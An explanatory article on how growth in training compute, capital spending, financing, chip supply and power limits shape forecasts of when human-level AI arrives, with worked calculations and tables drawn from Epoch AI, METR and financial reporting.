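# How compute and investment limits affect timelines to human-level AI

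## How computing power enters a forecast of human-level AI

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasts rely on surveys of researchers, prediction markets or the extrapolation of test scores. Others start from computing power, which the field calls compute, because the amount used to build leading AI models has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2010. That growth requires money, chips, electricity and training data. If any of these runs short, compute grows more slowly and the forecast date probably becomes later.

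### What a timeline forecast states

A complete forecast has a milestone, a date and a probability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in November 2026. They wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi used the same milestone and year but put the probability somewhat below one half. The two forecasts are easy to compare because they differ only in probability.

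Most disagreements between forecasts are hard to interpret because the forecasts may define human-level AI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines. Changing the wording within a single definition can move the answer by another ten to fifteen years.

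Human-level AI here means AI that does virtually all cognitive work at least as well as human experts. The definition doesn't include physical work or require firms to have adopted the system, which might take them years. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a narrower kind of system and could come first.

### Compute and its three uses

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Compute is the total number of these operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 running at full speed would take about 16,000 years to do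 this, so developers use very many chips at once. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center at the time could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, more than twenty times in a month.

Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training compute produces one model. Experiments, in which developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release, take more. Inference compute runs the finished models for users. Training and experiments together make up research compute, and the final training run is a small part of it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share of spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai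 and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. The final run's share of the FLOP actually performed is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

Training compute and research compute can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, while the company's research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who looked only at the training compute of OpenAI's newest model would have seen a decline.

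Inference uses a large part of total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split about equally between research and inference. More inference compute can also make a model more capable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that inference-time scaling, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, has led to particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reports that ten times the inference compute can substitute for about ten times the training compute at the same level of capability. Forecasts are still usually based on training compute, mainly because it has the longest record.

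### The training-compute identity

Four quantities multiply to give the training compute of a model:

training compute = spending × price-performance × share of hardware given to the run × length of the run

Spending is the money that the developer has put into hardware. Price-performance is the computing power, in FLOP per second, that a dollar of this hardware delivers. The share is a fraction between zero and one, and the length is a number of seconds. Dollars and seconds cancel, which leaves FLOP. Suppose, in round numbers, that a developer owns $20 billion of hardware, that each dollar of it delivers 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, and that half of it works on one run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The run then comes to

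(2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ × 0.5 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

a little under twice the figure for Grok 4.

Chips in a real training run operate below their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Denain and Wu assume that the main phase of training reaches 15–35% of peak speed, a ratio known as utilisation.

The calculation is shorter for the many developers who rent their chips. To compute the cost of a run, Denain and Wu divide its total FLOP by the FLOP one chip performs in an hour (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds), then multiply by the hourly price of a chip. At 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, both within the ranges they use, a dollar buys about 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and a billion dollars buys about 5.3 × 10²⁶, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4. The share of chips given to the run and the length of the run are not separate terms here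 because the cost is already based on chip-hours, but they still determine whether the developer can get that many chips for that long.

### Three ways to write a growth rate

Forecasters quote the same growth as a yearly factor, as a doubling time or in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. If *g* is the yearly factor, then

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *g*

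Fourfold growth a year is the same as doubling every six months, or growing by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. The table converts some current rates. The figure for OpenAI's computing power comes from Epoch AI's study of chip users, and the others come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November 2026.

| What grows | Factor per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
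|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2024 and 2025 | 4 | 6 months | 0.60 |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5 | 6.6 months | 0.54 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 21 months | 0.17 |

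Orders of magnitude are the most convenient of the three because they turn multiplication into addition. They also make it easy to calculate how many years a compute slowdown (slower growth, not a fall in compute) would add. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude, which takes 4.3 years at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and 7.5 years at 0.4, the present rate for new chips.

### How fast training compute has grown, and why

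The training compute of frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% interval is four to six). Epoch AI's longer series, which covers AI models of all kinds, shows growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010, most of it from higher spending. Two rows of the table provide a rough check on the fivefold figure. The cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which together imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49).

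The fivefold rate describes the years since 2020 well enough, but it is much less certain that growth continued at that rate over the past year. Developers of closed models publish little about their training, and there are few estimates for models released after early 2025.

Epoch AI used an older dataset to split the growth in training compute further, fitting a separate trend to each physical ingredient of a run for models released since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, while training compute grew about 4.2-fold. The three multiply to only 3.6 because many models lack data on at least one ingredient. In orders of magnitude, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The number of chips depends on both how much a developer spends on them and what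 share it uses for a single run. Chip speed grows at close to the same rate as price-performance, and the difference comes from changes in the price of a chip.

The split matters because the ingredients face different limits. Price-performance can keep rising for a long time. *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least a further fiftyfold improvement in AI chips. If all of that reached buyers as lower cost, it would sustain the current growth of 1.49-fold a year for about ten years, or the slower long-run rate of 1.3-fold for about fifteen. Spending can also grow for decades, but once it reaches a large, fixed share of the economy, it can grow only as fast as the economy does.

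Competition limits the length of training runs, because a developer who trains for too long gets overtaken by a competitor who starts later with better chips and better methods. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile for this reason, and that run lengths would reach that limit around 2027 if the trend continued, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier runs have already settled at about two months. Lengthening runs from two months to nine would multiply compute by 4.5, but only once. Without the 1.53-fold yearly growth in run length, the older dataset's 4.2-fold yearly growth in compute would fall to about 2.7-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

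The share of a developer's hardware devoted to one run is also limited, since it cannot exceed 100%. In 2025 a single frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power, according to *AI in 2030*, so that share can grow at most fortyfold. Developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Some of today's fivefold growth therefore comes from factors that will stop increasing.

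### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and it includes gains from better training data as well as from better algorithms proper. If new methods reach last year's capability with a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is three. Effective compute combines the two sources of improvement:

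effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The yearly growth rates of training compute and algorithmic progress add when expressed in orders of magnitude, but nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well. A February 2026 essay from Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. That is one order of magnitude a year, give or take about 0.7, and this uncertainty is as large as the measured yearly growth in training compute. Published estimates vary even more, from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Researchers have to infer the rate from a small number of released models, often without knowing how much compute went into them, and benchmark scores can overstate the gains.

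The formula is also flawed because it treats the efficiency gain as the same at every scale, which is false for some important inventions. The essay's example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design was 6.3-fold in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. When gains grow with scale like this, slower growth in compute also slows the measured progress in algorithms.

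### From compute to ability

Even a perfect projection of effective compute would not give a date for human-level AI. *AI in 2030* states that its method can extrapolate scores on tests where models are already improving, but cannot predict when AI will perform any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human, because nobody knows how much more compute that takes. A forecaster also needs a measure of ability that rises with effective compute, and a level on that measure that represents human-level AI.

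The most widely used measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the AI itself usually works several times faster. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, explains the procedure. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

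The time-horizon measure does not carry over easily to other work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could do in that time. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The biggest problem for forecasters is deciding which horizon counts as the milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used time horizons to set the effective compute required for an AI that automates coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they say this method has huge weaknesses because it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to that point.

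The forecaster first projects spending, then chips, memory and power, then training data, and converts any slowdown in compute into slower progress. The forecaster then allows for the software feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI software, and estimates how much compute human-level AI needs. The last step is to convert these results into yearly probabilities that people can plan with, using a hazard rate, which is the chance that human-level AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before.

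## Projecting how long spending can keep growing

Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending, so forecasters have to estimate how much companies and their investors will pay for compute each year and when growth in that spending must slow.

### Early affordability arguments

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. Ryan Carey replied the same year that the trend could last about ten years at most, because chips were getting cheaper far too slowly to keep it affordable. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calculated that if compute kept growing at the rate OpenAI had reported, the largest training run would cost more than the annual output of the United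 States within about five years.

Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the tenfold rate could not last, but their arguments did not rule out slower, still rapid growth. Compute kept growing about fivefold a year, and the cost of a frontier run kept rising 3.5-fold a year. To predict when growth will slow, a forecaster needs an explicit limit on spending and an estimate of the growth that will remain once spending reaches it.

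### Nesov's calculation

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, tracks the largest training system of each period. Each system consists of the chips, networking, buildings and power equipment used for one frontier training run.

| Year | Training system | Computing power (FLOP per second) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | |
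| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips, in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | | $770 billion |

Between 2022 and 2026, the computing power of these systems rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Their cost rises 2.35-fold a year between 2024 and 2026, and the last two prices in the table come from extending that rate. Nesov considered a $140 billion system borderline plausible, but thought a $770 billion system probably could not happen unless AI had become far more capable and valuable by then.

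Once spending stops rising, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov put at 1.4-fold a year. The systems of 2022 to 2028 span a 2,000-fold increase. To repeat it at the slower rate takes

log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years,

so an increase that took six years before 2028 would take until about 2050.

The wait depends heavily on how fast price-performance keeps improving. If it improves 1.49-fold a year, the rate since 2023, the wait is 19 years. At the long-run rate of 1.3-fold, the wait is 29 years. The assumption that budgets stay completely flat matters even more. If developers could still raise spending by 20% a year, compute would grow 1.68-fold a year and the wait would be about 15 years.

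One commenter on the essay objected that Nvidia's profit margins would collapse when demand stopped booming, cutting the cost of a data centre by 30–60%. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving comes only once and shortens the wait by 2.8 years. Another commenter built the projection from the supply side, multiplying the yearly growth in chip production (1.3-fold) by the yearly improvement in the chips themselves (1.2-fold) to get growth of 1.56-fold a year and a wait of 17 years. Nesov answered that wafers are also getting more expensive to make, so a larger supply of them would not help a developer on a fixed budget. The two sides disagree about how slow growth would become, but both expect it to fall to well under half its present rate, measured in orders of magnitude per year.

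### Has AI become a commercial success?

Nesov's slowdown happens only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, because a sufficiently profitable industry could pay for the $770 billion system. Since the essay appeared in the spring of 2025, the best available test of this condition has been the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn most of the money in frontier AI.

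*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is their recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. It was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. The sum is a little rough because OpenAI counts only its own share of sales made through cloud platforms, while Anthropic counts the full price.

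Growth has been less even since August. Anthropic's revenue rose around 47% in the third quarter, to about $17 billion, after rising more than 140% in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Growth of 47% every quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year. OpenAI's revenue also rose by nearly half in the third quarter, but its annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

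Revenue has also grown faster than the cost of compute. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure and had $1.16 billion in revenue, or about two dollars of spending per dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion and had $16.3 billion in revenue, or 55 cents per dollar, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The ratio rose slightly in the third quarter, to about 59 cents, and Anthropic returned to an operating loss.

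A developer whose revenue rises 2.35-fold a year can buy each of Nesov's systems with the same share of its income. The $25 billion system of 2026 costs about half of OpenAI's present annual revenue run rate. At the same ratio, a $140 billion system would require $280 billion of annual revenue, and a $770 billion system would require about $1.5 trillion, which is more than any company earns today. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which would exceed the 2.35-fold rate for one more year.

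Past that point the trend itself becomes implausible. You and Bye calculate that frontier AI revenue growing threefold a year would match the size of the present world economy in about six years. They argue that revenue growth must therefore slow within six years unless AI has reshaped the economy by then, but they don't forecast that revenue will grow that much. Some forecasters, including Ege Erdil, use revenue in this way to directly estimate when human-level AI will arrive.

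On this evidence, the 2028 system looks more likely than Nesov thought, and the 2030 system is still uncertain. The Ukrainian site Finance.ua reported in *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027. That would be twice the price of Nesov's 2028 system, a year earlier, but it is only a plan, and SpaceX raised far less when it went public in June.

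By contrast, OpenAI's long-range plan implies a large slowdown in compute growth. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company intends to spend around $600 billion on chips and data centres through the end of the decade. OpenAI was on course to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. If the $600 billion covers 2026 to 2030, annual spending would need to grow by about 45% a year, reaching some $220 billion in 2030. With price-performance rising 1.4-fold a year, OpenAI's compute would then double each year instead of quadrupling. Companies often revise such plans, however.

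### Longer lead times

Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Edelman and Ho argued that investors may also slow down before they run out of money, because larger projects take longer to build. When returns are uncertain, few investors would pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting models to reach customers, and see what those models earn before deciding on the next step. The lead time, from the decision to build until the capacity is in use, determines how long each step takes.

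Edelman and Ho estimated lead times from past projects:

| What the developer must do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
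| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

One estimate is that lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. At the time of that estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the value was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that growth rate held, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would push the date to about 2035.

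Five years is a surprisingly long delay for less than two orders of magnitude. It arises because every later round of investment takes longer than the one before. A simplified model gives the same result. Suppose that a round multiplies the stock by 2.2 and takes one year at today's scale, and that each tenfold increase adds a year to the length of a round. Growth by *K* orders of magnitude then takes

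years = (*K* + *K*² ÷ 2) ÷ log₁₀ 2.2

*K* is 1.82 for growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion. The straight extrapolation, which uses only the first term, gives 5.3 years, and adding the second term raises this to 10.2 years. The size of the effect is uncertain. Edelman and Ho thought it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only about four months, which brings the trillion-dollar date forward to 2032 in the simplified model.

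They also gave several reasons why lead times might matter less. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government that considered the work urgent could speed up construction further. Investors might learn to predict returns from test results, without waiting for customers. The argument applies to a developer's total compute, so training compute could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if developers gave a larger share of their total to training.

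Spending since then has not slowed the way the argument predicts. OpenAI's compute budget tripled in 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho took as their starting point. Developers have also committed to spending years ahead, before they could know the returns on current projects. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic revised S-1* in Financial Express. Such commitments weaken the premise that each round of investment comes only after the results of the last are known.

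Construction delays do occur, however, and they raise costs because developers that want capacity sooner than their suppliers can build it have to outbid other buyers. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Anthropic obtained $5 billion of compute in the third quarter through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts and were a main cause of its operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

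### Capital expenditure through 2028

Most of the money for new compute comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest cloud data centres. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is their spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year, up from the total of about $640 billion they forecast in January.

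Goldman Sachs, which adds Oracle to the group, expects growth to slow. The Chinese-language World Journal's *高盛預測：雲端巨頭AI支出明年將放緩* reports that Goldman forecasts AI spending by the five companies of $800 billion in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, then $1.2 trillion in 2027 (54% growth) and $1.4 trillion in 2028 (12%). Besides finance, Goldman's strategists mention shortages of power, labour and memory chips as possible limits. The research firm TrendForce, which counts nine companies, four of them Chinese, expects a 60% rise in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion. It had earlier estimated 50%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

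A slowdown in spending takes several years to fully affect the amount of compute in operation, because old chips keep running while companies install new ones. The next table uses Goldman's forecast to project the world's stock of AI compute. It assumes that price-performance rises 1.4-fold a year, the world's AI spending grows at the same rate as the five companies' spending, nobody retires any chips, and the stock tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates.

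| Year | Growth in capex | Growth in new compute installed | Growth in total stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.0-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 2027 | 1.54-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 2028 | 1.12-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 2029, if capex is flat | 1.0-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold |

The world's AI compute would nearly double in 2028 even with the sharp slowdown Goldman projects for that year. Spending would have to stay flat for several more years before growth in total compute fell to the 1.4-fold rate in Nesov's calculation.

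The 12% figure for 2028 deserves little confidence. Analysts' average forecast for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026), so their forecast was a third too low even after the year had begun. Still, Oracle, one of the five companies, expects its capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and fall in 2029, as UDN reported in *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that its capex will rise markedly in 2027.

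The size of the economy limits how far spending can grow. AI capex was on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output, or 3% of American GDP. Goldman strategists quoted in the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan say its share of GDP in 2027 will probably be higher than in any technology investment cycle since the railway expansion of the late nineteenth century.

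Nobody knows how large a share of world output capex can reach, but the date of the slowdown depends more on the growth rate than on that limit. At the 2026 pace of doubling every year, capex would go from 1% to 10% of world output in 3.3 years, and raising the assumed limit to 20% would add only one more year. At 54% annual growth, reaching 10% would take 5.3 years, and reaching 20% would take another 1.6.

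### Who pays for it

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of operating cash flow, but their capex overtook it in the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Epoch AI estimates that capex has been growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both rates continued for two years after that quarter, capex would be 1.9 times cash flow, and outside investors would have to supply nearly half of the capex.

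Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined $36.4 billion left after capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they had a shortfall of $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua, which cites the *Financial Times*. Microsoft still had cash left over. Investors disliked the quarterly results, and the four largest data-centre operators lost almost $900 billion of market value.

The companies are filling the gap with debt, new shares and leases. The five hyperscalers issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, from the Italian outlet LaC News24. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that their 2027 capex could reach $1.16 trillion and leave them about $163 billion short. They are highly profitable and have room to borrow, so one year's shortfall of that size would not stop their spending.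 Lenders would fund several years of growing shortfalls only if they believed that AI revenue would eventually catch up.

Goldman estimates that the five companies need AI revenue of around $300 billion a year over the next five years to break even, and that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the companies to earn strong returns. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year. These figures don't cover exactly the same sales, but break-even seems to be one or two years of strong growth away, and strong returns considerably further.

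AI developers can get data centres built with money that other companies borrow. This helps because lenders might refuse the developers first, since they have less cash and a shorter record than the hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic did this. In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme of American data centres. Other companies then borrowed nearly the whole amount, backed by Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

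About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for chips. Investors lent the money to a company set up to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the remaining losses on that portion, up to a limit. Of the guaranteed debt, $24 billion pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee, would be repaid last, and pays 8.5%. A further $15.2 billion finances five data centres on similar terms, with Google guaranteeing the rent.

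Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The case supports this for projects costing tens of billions of dollars, but it is weaker evidence for projects ten times larger, because lenders relied on Anthropic's credit alone for only a small part of the risk. The guarantors also sell to the industry they are guaranteeing, so in a downturn Broadcom would lose chip orders while facing claims on its guarantees. Google is already spending more than it takes in.

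Investors have so far been willing to help fund this growth. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November 2026 through its initial public offering and a private placement, WGCU reported in *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion in June. Anthropic has recently been spending close to $40 billion a year on compute, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, the money it raised would cover more than two and a half years of compute. But its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and if that continued, the money would last about a year.

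OpenAI's finances are tighter. CNA, citing *The Information*, reports that the company will probably use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI has postponed its own public offering until 2027.

### Taking a larger share of existing compute

A frontier developer's compute can grow faster than total spending for a while if the developer takes compute that would otherwise have gone to other users. According to Epoch AI, at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Anthropic probably more than a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Google and Meta together own around a third of the world's total but use much of theirs for advertising, recommendations and cloud customers. The five best-equipped developers, including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than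 half of the world's AI compute.

Cloud companies have rented out much of the rest on long contracts, so a developer that wants it must usually pay more than the present user. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026, when it agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, which is more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

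Goldman's forecast gives a rough date for when this room runs out. Assume OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and that the world's stock grows as in the table above. If their compute quadruples every year, their share reaches 28% at the end of 2026, 46% at the end of 2027 and 97% at the end of 2028. If it only triples each year, their share is 41% at the end of 2028 and passes 100% during 2030. Other users will keep some of the compute, so growth would slow before the share reached 100% in either case.

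A developer can also give a larger share of its own compute to a single training run, but customers and experiments limit how large that share can be. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size expected for GPT-5 from the trend in earlier GPT models, needed at least 200,000 chips and probably more. It would have tied up around half of the company's chips for three months, which Josh You called "pretty irresponsible" for a company that had to serve users and test new methods. The shortage of chips helps explain why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

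Once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's supply of compute, their compute can keep quadrupling only if the world's total does too. In the Goldman scenario, that would require capex to jump from $1.4 trillion in 2028 to about $6 trillion in 2029 and $18 trillion in 2030, the last of which is roughly 15% of today's world output. Epoch AI judges such growth feasible only if AI has started to accelerate the economy dramatically. Otherwise, growth in the leading developers' compute would slow towards the growth rate of the world's stock around 2028 to 2030, close to the date Nesov estimated from the price of a single training system.

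## Projecting what chips, memory and power allow

Developers can buy compute only as fast as factories can make chips and utilities can power them. A forecaster can therefore make a second projection, based on physical supply, by estimating how many chips and how much memory and power will be available in a given year, calculating the largest training run that each would allow, and taking the smallest of these. If developers could pay for a larger run than that, supply sets the pace of growth; otherwise, money does.

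In a 2024 study, Epoch AI projected how large AI training runs could be by 2030. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would raise the largest run from the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to about 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI examined whether power, chip manufacturing, delays inside the training process or a shortage of data would prevent this growth. It did not forecast whether anyone would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars needed.

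### Power

An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts with its share of servers, networking and cooling. The 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 therefore needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much computing per watt, 8-bit arithmetic to double that again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power requirement 24-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). American data centres together consumed about 20 GW on average in 2024.

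Epoch AI then estimated how much power a developer could get. Company plans and statements from utilities pointed to single campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030. The formula for converting power into training compute is

largest run = (power ÷ watts per chip) × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × length of run

With a fourfold efficiency gain, the 1,700 watts fall to 425. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If chips run at a third of their peak speed for 300 days, a 5 GW campus allows

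(5 × 10⁹ ÷ 425) × (2 × 10¹⁵) × ⅓ × (2.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP,

which matches Epoch AI's figure for a campus of that size. Its full range for one campus was 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

A developer can get more power by spreading a run over several sites. To estimate how much, Epoch AI projected that American data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Non-AI uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest AI company might hold a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one run, or 8 GW. Uncertainty about the growth rates widened the estimate to 2–45 GW, enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

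AI's power use has since grown much faster than the 2024 projection. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the power draw of the world's AI chips at more than 10 GW by January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, and its *AI chips* reports that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. American AI capacity was therefore around 14 GW at the start of 2026. The 2024 projection, which started from 3 GW at the end of 2023 and grew 47% a year, would have given only 6.5 GW. The comparison is rough because the newer figure includes chips that were not yet running, but the gap is too large for those chips to explain all of it.

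In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI systems had doubled every year since 2019. If American AI capacity also doubles yearly, in early 2027 it will pass the 30 GW that Epoch AI projected for 2030. Epoch AI deliberately used cautious forecasts from utilities and analysts, so a low estimate was to be expected.

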